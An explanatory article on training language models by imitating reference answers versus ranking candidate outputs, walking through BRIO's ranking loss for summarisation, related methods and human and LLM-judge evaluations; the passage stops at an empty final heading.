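# Learning from preferences versus learning from references: when ranking candidate outputs teaches a language model more than imitating gold answers

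## What is the difference between imitating a reference answer and ranking candidates?

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next word in very large text collections, which is called pretraining. They then train it further to summarise, answer questions or follow instructions well. One way to do this is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or maximum likelihood (MLE) training. It uses a reference answer, a gold output that a person or a stronger model wrote for a given input, and raises the probability that the model gives to exactly that text. Ranking, or learning from preferences, uses several possible outputs for the same input. A person or a program orders them by quality, and training teaches the model to give the better ones a higher probability than the worse ones.

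Many current models learn from both reference answers and ranked candidates. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists three training stages: pretraining, instruction tuning on correct responses, and preference alignment on pairs of accepted and rejected continuations. The RLHF Book lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* adds reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. Researchers have compared imitation with ranking in summarisation, label prediction, explanation writing and instruction following, with mixed results.

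### The probability of a whole text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin, with a vocabulary of four words, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The probability of a whole text *y* for an input *x* is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

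$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *y*₍<t₎ stands for all the tokens before it, and *T* is the length of the text.

Suppose the input is a question about someone's morning, the reference answer is "I took a long walk", and the model gives the five words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.008. Products like this soon become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Here the natural logarithms add up to about −4.83. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so long texts tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality.

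### What the imitation loss rewards

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Imitation uses the cross-entropy loss, which for a reference answer *y*\* is the negative log-probability of that answer:

$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

For the five-word answer the loss is 4.83, and almost half of it comes from the improbable word "long". Written out in full, the loss at each position is a sum over the entire vocabulary, in which the reference token has a weight of one and every other token a weight of zero. At the fourth position of the example it might look like this:

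| Next token after "I took a" | Probability | Weight | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | 0.10 | 1 | 2.30 |
| short | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| photo | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

"Short" would be a good answer and "the" would be ungrammatical, but both have a weight of zero. The probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of "long" lowers the others, though not equally. A training step lowers the raw score of each token other than "long" in proportion to its current probability, so the score of "short" falls 3,000 times as much as that of "the". Other training examples may well have "short" as their reference, and these raise its score. Across a large data set, the model therefore approaches the frequencies with which its reference writers chose each word, and a word's frequency is only a rough guide to its quality.

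The same holds for whole answers. "I went for a stroll" is close in meaning to the reference and "I took a long wall" is nonsense, but the imitation loss includes neither sentence. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which trained summarisers with a ranking loss, pointed out that a model with zero imitation loss would give zero probability to every summary except the reference. The loss also doesn't specify which of two imperfect summaries should be more probable. Label smoothing, a common modification, moves a small share of the target weight from the reference token to the rest of the vocabulary, but it spreads that share equally and so doesn't rank the alternatives.

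### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

In the formula above, the model predicts each token from the reference tokens before it, even where it would have predicted different ones. This procedure is called teacher forcing, and *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces it to Williams and Zipser in 1989. When the model is in use, there is no reference, so it has to continue from the tokens it has already produced.

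Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The model is trained only on text from the data set, so a mistake in use puts it in a context unlike any in training, where further mistakes are more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes this as a case of covariate shift, the statistical term for a difference between the inputs in training and those in use.

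An early remedy was to mix the model's own tokens into training. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) chose at random, at each position, whether the model would continue from the true previous token or one of its own, and used its own tokens more often as training went on. On an image-captioning task, this raised the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with reference captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. A model that always continued from its own tokens reached only 11.2. Ranzato and colleagues illustrated a side effect of the method with the same reference sentence, "I took a long walk". If the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the target for the fifth position is still "walk", so training pushes the model to repeat the word.

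Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters. *Flipped Classroom* (2022) cites work by He and colleagues, who concluded that exposure bias affects language generation less seriously than most researchers believe. The literature review in *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) lists one analysis that connects exposure bias with hallucination in machine translation and another that questions how large the bias is in open-ended text.

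Long chains of reasoning have brought the issue back. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on complete solutions from larger ones, then compared its next-token predictions after the larger model's text and after its own. These predictions diverged further as the text grew longer. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, since different contexts should produce different predictions even in a model that makes no errors. For a more direct test, they let the small model write until it strayed too far, had the larger model supply a correction, and trained the small model on its own missteps together with the correction. Scores on reasoning tasks improved by about 3% on average.

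Imitation has two separate weaknesses, exposure bias and not learning which outputs are better than others, and a ranking loss doesn't automatically fix both. Like imitation, a ranking loss uses the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens are ones the model actually produces, errors included, if the output came from the model being trained, but exposure bias remains if another model or a person wrote it.

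### How a model produces an output

The simplest way to turn probabilities into text is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. It can miss the most probable text. Suppose "took" has a probability of 0.6 and "went" has 0.4, and the most probable next word has a probability of 0.5 after "took" and 0.9 after "went". Greedy decoding picks "took" and produces a two-word text with a probability of 0.30, although the most probable one starting with "went" has a probability of 0.36.

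A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different texts of twenty words, which is too many to check. Beam search explores only some of them. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token, discards all but the most probable, and repeats. If it kept two partial texts, it would find the 0.36 path above. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of partial texts it keeps.

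Beam search chooses among texts by probability, so it works well only where more probable texts are also better. According to Jurafsky and Martin, it does well in tightly constrained tasks such as machine translation. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that in open-ended writing, beam search produces bland, incoherent or repetitive text.

Most current systems therefore use sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. In the four-word example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. Nucleus sampling, the remedy that *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* proposed, removes the long tail of improbable tokens before drawing. Ranking needs several different outputs for the same input, which a system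 can produce by sampling repeatedly or by keeping more than one result of a beam search.

### Scoring an output against a reference answer: ROUGE

Researchers need a quick way to measure how good these outputs are. In summarisation, the usual choice has been ROUGE, a family of scores that Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004). ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the output, and ROUGE-2 is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Later papers usually report a version that also includes the share of the output's words that match the reference, so that padding lowers the score.

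In Lin's example, the reference "police killed the gunman" contains three pairs of adjacent words. The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share only the pair "the gunman" with it, so both score 1/3 on ROUGE-2, even though the second reverses the meaning. ROUGE-L separates them, at 0.75 and 0.5, because it depends on word order across the whole sentence. ROUGE measures resemblance to one particular wording, so a correct summary in other words can score poorly.

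### Candidates, rankers and preference pairs

A candidate is an output that is compared with others for the same input. The ranker is whatever puts the candidates in order. It can be a person, an overlap score such as ROUGE, a program that checks a label, a reward model (a model trained to predict preferences), or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare or score outputs). A preference pair consists of two candidates for the same input, one marked better and the other worse, usually called "chosen" and "rejected".

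Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the post-training chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example of a preference pair for the question "What is malaria?" The chosen candidate is a definition from a public health agency, and the rejected one is a claim not to know. Annotators can also rank a longer list. Ranking *N* candidates yields *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking four yields six pairs, while picking only the best of the four yields three. Pairs can also come from votes on sites such as Reddit and StackExchange. For the UltraFeedback data set, researchers had GPT-4 rank the outputs of a range of models. One reason to collect comparisons is that judging answers doesn't require the skill to write them.

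### The loss and the source of judgement

"Learning from references" and "learning from preferences" sound like opposites, but the names run together two decisions that a developer can make independently. One is which loss to use, imitation or comparison. The other is where the judgement of quality comes from. Almost any combination is possible:

| Source of judgement | Imitation loss | Ranking loss |
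|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Raise the probability of the reference itself | Order candidates by their similarity to the reference |
| Person | Imitate the candidate that the person picked | Put the person's chosen candidate above the rejected one |
| Label check | Imitate sampled outputs that end in the right label | Put outputs with the right label above outputs with a wrong one |
| LLM judge | Imitate the candidates with the highest scores | Order candidates by the judge's verdict |

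The usual names make the top right cell easy to overlook. *BRIO* belongs there because it ranked candidates by their ROUGE scores against the reference summary, without preferences from a person or judge. A label check is also partly a reference method, since it needs a gold label, though it leaves the rest of the output free.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) covered several of these cells in *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*. They had a large language model write summaries and trained a smaller summariser to imitate them. They also trained with a ranking loss, ordering candidate summaries by similarity to the large model's summary in some experiments and by the large model's own evaluation in others.

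The table leaves out training by reward. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues sampled outputs from their model and used reinforcement learning to raise the expected BLEU or ROUGE score. Their method needs reference answers to compute the score, but the score applies to the finished output, and the model can earn it with wording that differs from the reference.

Experiments that change both the loss and the source of the training signal are hard to interpret. If a model trained on GPT-4's rankings beats a model that imitated summaries from a news website, the cause may be the ranking loss, or GPT-4 may be a better source of judgement than the website. A cleaner test gives both models the same source, for example by training one to imitate a set of references and the other to rank candidates by their similarity to those references. Even then, the ranking model also trains on a range of candidate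 outputs that the references don't contain.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a later ranking loss, measures how far the model being trained has moved from a frozen copy of its starting point, called the "reference policy". The reference policy is a model that assigns a probability to any text, and should not be confused with a reference answer, which is a single text. DPO needs a reference policy and preference pairs, but no reference answers.

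## How does BRIO's ranking loss work?

BRIO, the summarisation method of Liu and colleagues, combines imitation of the reference summary with a ranking loss over the model's own summaries. It starts from a model that already summarises well. For CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news articles with short highlights as reference summaries, that model was BART, trained on the task by imitation.

Liu and colleagues first tested whether BART assigned higher probabilities to its better summaries. For each article, they compared the probabilities of two BART candidates, the one with the highest ROUGE score and the one with the lowest. BART gave the better candidate the higher probability in 54.80% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Few pairs were probably close in quality, since the better candidates averaged 53.99 on ROUGE-1 and the worse ones 33.48. After training with BRIO, the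 model gave the better candidate the higher probability in 79.63% of cases.

The test covers only summaries that BART produced, so all of them were fairly probable. BART would presumably rank any of them above a random string of words, but its probabilities were little help in choosing among fairly probable texts, which is what beam search has to do.

Chat models have shown a similar weakness. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model gave the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. On one data set, four models, including Llama 2 and Gemma, did so for 53–54% of pairs when the probabilities were adjusted for length and 40–42% when they weren't, even though all four had already been trained on preferences. These figures aren't directly comparable with BART's, because the answers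 came from existing data sets and people may disagree about which is better. Chen and colleagues also trained several models to imitate the preferred answers, but this didn't raise accuracy significantly, because imitation doesn't involve comparing answers.

### Ranking before BRIO

Researchers in machine translation trained systems on ordered candidates long before BRIO. The systems of the time described each candidate translation by a list of numerical features and added these up with adjustable weights. Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, set the weights by comparing candidates in pairs. They illustrated the problem with two French sentences:

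| French sentence | Candidate | Quality | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| il ne va pas | he does not go | 0.42 | 2 |
| | he goes not | 0.28 | 0 |
| | she not go | 0.12 | −11 |
| je ne vais pas | I do not go | 0.34 | 7 |
| | we do not go | 0.18 | −7 |
| | I go not | 0.15 | 3 |

MERT, the most popular method for setting the weights, used only the top-scoring translation of each sentence. Here the top-scoring translations of both sentences are already the best available, so MERT would find nothing to correct. Comparing pairs also shows that the system scores "I go not" above the slightly better "we do not go". In practice Hopkins and May would have skipped that pair, because they wanted to separate good translations from bad ones and ignored differences in quality below 0.05. Their method matched the translation quality of existing methods and, unlike MERT, could handle thousands of features.

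*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) trains a translation model on up to 100 sampled translations of each sentence. It minimises the expected error, the average of the candidates' errors weighted by their probabilities. Better translations have lower errors, down to −1. In the paper's three-candidate example, the expected error is −0.50 when the model has the order backwards and −0.71 when it has the order right. It falls further, to −0.83, if the probability of the best candidate then rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Minimum risk training therefore keeps moving probability to the best candidate after the order is correct, whereas BRIO's ranking loss can reach zero and stop changing the probabilities.

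*Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) compared five losses that score whole candidate translations. One trained the model to score the best candidate above each of the others, but not to order the rest. Combining any of the five with imitation worked better than imitation alone. In a separate test of the expected-error loss, imitation alone reached a BLEU score of 32.21, the expected-error loss alone 32.45, and the two together 32.85. Liu and colleagues followed this work when they added an imitation loss to BRIO's ranking loss.

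BRIO's ranking loss comes from summarisation. *Extractive Summarization as Text Matching* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used it to choose among summaries made of sentences copied from the article. Liu and Liu then applied it to summaries written by BART in *SimCLS* (2021). They trained a second model, RoBERTa, to score 16 of BART's candidates and pick one. BART's normal output averaged 44.39 on ROUGE-1 and the best of the 16 candidates averaged 54.36, so there was a lot to gain from choosing well. A random candidate averaged 43.98, almost as much as the normal output, which fits the weak result in the ordering test.

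SimCLS leaves BART unchanged, so the summariser doesn't learn from the comparisons. BRIO removes the second model and uses the summariser's own probability as the score, so training the score also changes which summaries the model writes.

### A target with room for more than one summary

Where imitation aims to give all the probability to the reference summary, BRIO aims for a distribution that leaves some of it for the candidates. If *S*\* is the reference, *Ŝ* the set of candidates and *M* the measure of quality, the target has three conditions:

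$$
\begin{aligned}
p(S^*) &= 1-\beta \\
\sum_{S \in \hat{S}} p(S) &= \beta \\
p(S_i) &> p(S_j) \quad \text{whenever } M(S_i) > M(S_j)
\end{aligned}
$$

The candidates share a total probability of β, and a better candidate must get more of it than a worse one, though the target doesn't specify how much more. This resembles label smoothing, but it applies to whole summaries and ranks them. The target is more a motivation for the training than an exact description of it, because BRIO's loss has no term that makes the candidates' probabilities add up to β. The ranking loss covers only the ordering requirement, which it applies to a length-adjusted score.

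### Producing and ordering the candidates

Liu and colleagues used diverse beam search to generate 16 candidate summaries for each training article. Ordinary beam search often produces several nearly identical summaries. Diverse beam search divides its partial texts into groups and penalises a group for choosing words that earlier groups chose at the same position. Liu and colleagues then computed each candidate's ROUGE score against the reference and sorted the candidates from best, *S*₁, to worst, *S*₁₆. Another measure of quality could replace ROUGE.

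The candidates stay the same throughout a training run, although the model changes. Edunov and colleagues measured how this shortcut affects translation. Generating new candidates at every step gave a BLEU score of 32.85, while reusing candidates generated before training gave 32.44 but made training 26 times as fast.

### Scoring a candidate

A candidate's score is its log-probability given the article, divided by a power of its length:

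$$f(S) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{|S|} \log p(s_t \mid D, S_{<t})}{|S|^{\alpha}}$$

Here *D* is the article, *s*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and |*S*| is the number of tokens. The division offsets the lower probabilities of longer texts. Chen and colleagues found low accuracy without an adjustment for length, probably partly because people often prefer the longer answer, which tends to have a lower probability.

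The exponent α controls how strong the correction is. Suppose two summaries have 40 and 60 tokens, and each token has an average log-probability of −0.5:

| Length | Sum of log-probabilities | *f* with α = 0.6 | *f* with α = 1 | *f* with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | −20 | −2.19 | −0.50 | −0.0125 |
| 60 tokens | −30 | −2.57 | −0.50 | −0.0083 |

With α = 1, the score is the average per token and the two summaries tie. A smaller α favours the shorter summary, and a larger α favours the longer one. Liu and colleagues used 2 for CNN/DailyMail, whose references average 56 words, and 0.6 for XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. In both cases they copied the value from the original model's beam search, so BRIO trains the same score that beam search later uses to compare finished summaries.

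### The ranking loss

The loss goes through every pair of candidates in which *S*ᵢ is better than *S*ⱼ:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i} \sum_{j>i} \max\bigl(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\bigr)$$

Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs. A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better candidate's score is ahead by at least the margin, (*j* − *i*)λ. Otherwise it adds the shortfall. This is called a hinge loss because it is flat at zero and then rises in a straight line.

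The required margin between two candidates' scores grows with their distance in rank. Neighbours must differ by at least λ, and the best and worst of 16 candidates by at least 15λ. Zhong and colleagues introduced this rule, reasoning that candidates further apart in the ranking should also be further apart in score. If each candidate outscores the next by at least λ, all the larger margins are met too.

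However, the required gap depends only on rank, so two neighbours whose ROUGE scores differ by a tenth of a point need the same gap as two that differ by ten points. Edunov and colleagues instead based their margins on the actual difference in quality, and Hopkins and May threw out pairs that were too close. BRIO keeps such pairs, so some of its training signal may come from differences in wording that no reader would care about.

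The right value of λ depends on the size of the scores. Liu and colleagues tuned it on validation data and chose 0.001 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.1 for XSum. Most of that difference probably comes from α. As the 40-token example shows, raising α from 0.6 to 2 makes a score more than a hundred times smaller, so the margin has to shrink too.

### A worked example

Suppose an article has three candidates, A, B and C, in order from best to worst. The model gives them scores of −1.00, −0.70 and −0.90, so the best candidate has the lowest score. With λ = 0.1, the three pairs contribute:

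- A and B: max(0, −0.70 + 1.00 + 0.1) = 0.40
- A and C: max(0, −0.90 + 1.00 + 0.2) = 0.30
- B and C: max(0, −0.90 + 0.70 + 0.1) = 0

The total is 0.70. B already leads C by 0.20, more than the margin of 0.1, so that pair has no effect. A is the better candidate in the other two pairs, one against B and one against C. A training step therefore raises *f*(A) with a weight of 2 and lowers *f*(B) and *f*(C) with a weight of 1 each.

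To see where this leads, treat the three scores as numbers that can move freely, and let a weight of 1 move a score by 0.05 per step:

| | *f*(A) | *f*(B) | *f*(C) | Loss (A, B) | Loss (A, C) | Loss (B, C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.00 | −0.70 | −0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Step 1 | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.95 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Step 2 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
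| Step 3 | −0.75 | −0.85 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After two steps, A and B have equal scores. Without a margin, the loss would already be zero, and the slightest change could put B ahead again. With the margin, training takes one more step, after which the ranking loss on this article is zero and no longer changes the model. In a real model, all three scores depend on the same parameters, so a change that makes A more probable can also raise B's score if the two summaries share many words.

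An imitation step on the same article would use a loss that doesn't include these three scores. The step could still change all three, because the candidates share words with the reference, but nothing in the loss specifically favours A over B.

### Why the ranking loss needs imitation

Liu and colleagues trained two versions of the model. BRIO-Ctr uses the ranking loss alone. It scores a set of candidate summaries written by the original BART and picks the one with the highest score, as RoBERTa does in SimCLS. It can no longer write summaries itself, and Liu and colleagues report results for it only as a selector.

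One reason is that the ranking loss depends only on differences between scores. If the candidates in the example had scores of −51.00, −50.70 and −50.90, the loss would still be 0.70 and the training step would have the same weights. The model can therefore rank its candidates perfectly while making all of them extremely improbable. The probability they lose goes to other texts, which may be nonsense and which the loss does not include.

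When Edunov and colleagues added the reference to the candidates in translation, the model learned to give low probabilities to almost everything, with the reference slightly ahead, and this ruined its translations. BRIO's ranking loss leaves the reference out, whereas SimCLS could safely include a term that ranks the reference above the candidates because its scoring model doesn't generate text.

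A candidate's score also doesn't show how its probability is spread over its tokens. Suppose a three-token text has a probability of 0.125. Each token might have a probability of 0.5, or the first might have 0.125 and the other two 1. The ranking loss treats these cases as identical. But greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so in the second case it would almost certainly choose a different first token and miss the text. Beam search would also miss it if enough other openings were more probable.

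BRIO-Mul, the second version, therefore adds the two losses together:

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \gamma L_{\text{rank}}$$

The imitation loss keeps the model's token-by-token predictions usable while the ranking loss adjusts how the model ranks whole summaries. The reference now serves both as the text to reproduce and as the standard for sorting candidates by ROUGE.

Liu and colleagues set γ to 100 on all their data sets. The two losses are on different scales, so this doesn't mean that ranking matters a hundred times as much as imitation. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE scores rose as they increased γ to 100 and fell at 1,000. BRIO-Mul also scored higher than BRIO-Ctr on that data set. It is simpler to use because it generates a summary with ordinary beam search, without a separate round of scoring.

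Later ranking losses such as SLiC and DPO also compare the log-probabilities of whole candidates, and they too need something to stop good answers from becoming less probable along with bad ones.

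## How much did ranking improve summaries, and who judged them?

In 2022, Liu and colleagues' BRIO achieved the highest ROUGE scores then reported on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. On CNN/DailyMail, it raised BART's ROUGE-1 score from 44.29 to 47.78. On XSum, it raised the score of PEGASUS, another pretrained summariser, from 47.46 to 49.07. On a third collection, from the *New York Times*, ROUGE-1 rose from 55.78 to 57.75.

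BART and PEGASUS had learned by imitation from the same reference summaries, so BRIO's advantage didn't come from better references. But BRIO's training also used ROUGE to rank the candidates, so the method was designed to raise ROUGE scores, and a higher score doesn't show that readers would like the summaries better. Later researchers asked people and large language models to compare summaries, and their verdicts often differed.

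### Where BRIO's gains came from

BRIO-Ctr, which only picks one of BART's 16 candidates, scored 47.28 on CNN/DailyMail, so choosing better among summaries BART could already write was enough to get most of the gain. On the *New York Times* articles, selection alone added only 0.2 points, and nearly all of the gain came from BRIO-Mul, which writes its own summaries.

The ranking weight γ affected the score, but it didn't have to be exact. On CNN/DailyMail, where a weight of 100 worked best, a weight of 1 gave a score of 46.01, about half the gain from the best weight. A weight of 10 gave 47.22, and 1,000 gave 46.83. A high weight also made training faster, and the model reached its best score in less than one pass through the data.

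Liu and colleagues then had the trained model write new candidates and trained it again on those. This raised the score only slightly, to 48.01. Just 100 training articles were enough for a gain of 1.5 points over BART.

### Did more probable summaries become better ones?

One test of whether probability had become a better guide to quality is to widen the beam search, which usually finds more probable summaries. If they are also better, the scores should rise. On CNN/DailyMail, the ROUGE-1 scores were:

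| Partial texts kept | BART | BRIO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.29 | 47.78 |
| 10 | 43.83 | 47.98 |
| 20 | 43.53 | 48.07 |
| 50 | 43.06 | 48.18 |
| 100 | 42.79 | 48.23 |

BART's summaries got worse as the search widened, while BRIO's got slightly better. The wider search is hardly worth using in practice, because it takes about 25 times as much computation to gain less than half a point. But this comparison is more convincing evidence about the models' probabilities than the headline scores are, because it changes only the search and keeps each model and its training the same.

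Liu and colleagues also measured how well the order of the candidates by probability matched their order by ROUGE. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders. When each model ranked 16 of its own summaries, the average correlation was 0.047 for BART and 0.184 for BRIO. In a fairer comparison, both models ranked the same 16 summaries from PEGASUS, and the correlation was 0.121 for BART and 0.277 for BRIO.

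Even after training on ranked candidates, the model's order correlated only weakly with the ROUGE order. BRIO did much better in the earlier ordering test because that test used only the best and worst candidates for each article, while the correlation also depends on ordering the closely scored candidates in between.

Ranking also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that gives its chosen words an average probability of 70% is right about 70% of the time. Here a word counted as right if it matched the reference summary. On CNN/DailyMail, BART had an average confidence of 74% but an accuracy of only 37%. For BRIO the figures were 67% and 43%, and the calibration error, a weighted average of the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.41 to 0.27. On XSum the error fell from 0.24 to 0.14, almost entirely because the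 model became less confident; its accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. The measure counts a good paraphrase as a mistake, so it is better evidence of agreement with the reference than of whether the model is less confident when it is wrong.

### The "click here" summaries

BRIO also copied less from the articles. In its summaries, 24% of the pairs of neighbouring words didn't occur in the article, compared with 9% for BART and 49% for the reference summaries. BRIO's advantage over BART was largest for articles whose reference summaries used a lot of new wording.

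The clearest change in the text involved a flaw in the data. Of the 11,490 reference summaries in the CNN/DailyMail test set, 331 contained the phrase "click here", left over from a link on the original web page. BART had learned to produce the phrase and used it in 96 of its summaries, including one of a cycling race that ended with "click here for more cycling news". BRIO never used the phrase in its summaries of the test set.

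BRIO was still trained partly to imitate reference summaries with the same flaw. Liu and colleagues suggest that the ranking loss removed the phrase because candidates containing it rarely had high ROUGE scores. Most references don't mention a link, so a candidate that mentions one usually has several words that don't match the reference. Ranking lowers the phrase's probability whenever it makes a candidate worse than the alternatives, even though imitation raises it whenever the phrase occurs in a reference.

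To check that the gains weren't peculiar to ROUGE, Liu and colleagues trained another version on candidates in the order of their BERTScore. This measure compares texts through a language model's internal representations of their words, so it can give credit for synonyms. Both versions improved on both measures:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| BART, imitation only | 44.29 | 27.38 |
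| BRIO, candidates in ROUGE order | 47.78 | 32.11 |
| BRIO, candidates in BERTScore order | 47.53 | 32.59 |

Liu and colleagues reasonably concluded that BRIO wasn't exploiting the weaknesses of one measure, but both measures compare a summary with the same reference. If the reference leaves out the article's main point, a summary that includes it can score lower on both than one that omits it. The team didn't ask people to compare the summaries, so the 2022 results don't show whether BRIO's were better for readers.

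### A language model as the source of references and rankings

By 2023, several studies had found that people preferred summaries from large language models to the reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail and XSum. A summariser that learns from those references, by imitation or by ranking, learns from a poor standard. Liu, Shi and colleagues therefore replaced the references with a large language model and asked whether ranking still had an advantage. However, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human summaries with those of five language models on five other data sets and found an advantage for the human ones.

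The summariser was again BART, which has about 350 million parameters. It was first trained to imitate around 10,000 summaries from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. Training then split into two branches. One continued to imitate summaries from a large language model. The other combined imitation with a BRIO-style ranking loss, for which the large language model ranked eight of BART's own candidates for each article. Liu, Shi and colleagues kept the cost of calling the large model about the same in both branches. On XSum, for example, the imitation branch used 1,000 summaries from GPT-4 and the ranking branch used 500 rankings. Matching the cost makes the comparison useful to someone with a fixed budget, though the two branches learned from different articles and different amounts of text.

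In one experiment the large model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Its ranking was simply the order of the average log-probabilities that it gave to the candidates' tokens. The results depended on the measure:

| Summariser | Average log-probability under text-davinci-003 | ROUGE-1 against its summaries |
|---|---|---|
| BART with the original references | −0.789 | 46.85 |
| BART, imitation of text-davinci-003 | −0.420 | 59.50 |
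| BART, ranking by text-davinci-003 | −0.318 | 56.21 |
| text-davinci-003 itself | −0.271 | 100 |

After ranking only about 100 examples, the ranking branch came close to the score that the large model gave its own summaries. The imitation branch's wording was more similar to the large model's. Each branch did best on the measure closest to its training target, so neither measure is enough to tell which summaries were better.

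Liu, Shi and colleagues also used GPT-4 to supply both the summaries and the rankings, prompting it to explain its judgement and then list the candidates from best to worst. Measured against GPT-4's summaries, the model trained to imitate them had a ROUGE-1 score of 63.22 and the model trained on rankings scored 58.65, but GPT-4 favoured the ranking model when it acted as a judge. A BART model trained on rankings from GPT-3.5 also did better than one that imitated GPT-4, although GPT-3.5 was the weaker model.

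They repeated the experiment with FLAN-T5, a summariser with three billion parameters. After ranking, it did very well with GPT-4 as the judge, but its summaries were about 15% longer than after imitation. LLM judges tend to favour longer texts, so this result is hard to interpret. Length doesn't fully explain it, since the model still won 9 of 20 comparisons in which its summary was shorter.

A last experiment tested the loss more cleanly by giving two BART models the same source of judgement. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, wrote about 280,000 reference summaries. One model learned to imitate them, and the other also learned to rank candidates by how closely their content matched the references. The ranking model's summaries matched Llama-2's content better, with a similarity score of 53.25 against 50.71, and had a higher ROUGE-1 score, 60.55 against 58.96. The two models' summaries had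 almost the same average length. Ranking therefore helped the model match its references more closely even when it had plenty of data to imitate, but both scores still measured similarity to those references.

### What people preferred

For a judgement that didn't depend on a reference or a language model, three of the co-authors compared pairs of summaries for 50 articles, in random order. They chose the better one overall or declared a tie, which counted as a win for both models. Here "ranking" and "imitation" refer to BART models trained in these ways:

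| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by GPT-4 vs imitation of GPT-4 | 39 | 17 |
| Ranking with Llama-2 references vs imitation of Llama-2 | 31 | 22 |
| BART with the original references vs GPT-3.5 | 2 | 49 |
| Imitation of GPT-4 vs GPT-3.5 | 18 | 35 |
| Imitation of Llama-2 vs GPT-3.5 | 18 | 38 |
| Ranking with Llama-2 references vs GPT-3.5 | 25 | 28 |

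Ranking beat imitation in both direct comparisons. Excluding ties, it won 33 to 11 in the GPT-4 experiment and 28 to 19 in the Llama-2 experiment. If the two methods were equally good, a split as uneven as the first would occur less than 1% of the time, and one as uneven as the second about a quarter of the time. The GPT-4 experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for ranking, but its two branches received different kinds of information. The Llama-2 experiment isolates the effect of the loss better and also favors ranking, but with much less certainty. Better references also helped, even without ranking. BART won 2 comparisons against GPT-3.5 when trained to imitate the original references and 18 when trained to imitate GPT-4.

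The co-authors were careful readers, but they had designed the methods. Liu, Shi and colleagues also paid crowd workers to compare three of the BART models with GPT-3.5 on 100 articles. Ranking brought no visible benefit in these comparisons. The model that imitated GPT-4 won 41 times to GPT-3.5's 62, and the one trained on GPT-4's rankings won 39 times to GPT-3.5's 61. The crowd workers never compared imitation and ranking directly, and each had only two minutes per task, so they may have missed differences that the co-authors noticed.

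Agreement was low within both groups. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.064 for the crowd workers and 0.044 for the co-authors. The co-authors agreed with each other only 55% of the time.

Their explanations suggest that the disagreement wasn't just carelessness. For an article about a poll on the British monarchy, one reader preferred the BART summary because it was more concise. Another thought the two summaries nearly identical but chose GPT-3.5's because it repeated that the figures came from a poll. The third also chose GPT-3.5's, because it began by naming the source. When two summaries are both good, a preference can depend on what the reader values. A total over 50 articles can still reveal a large difference between models, but it is unreliable for detecting a small one.

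### What GPT-4 preferred

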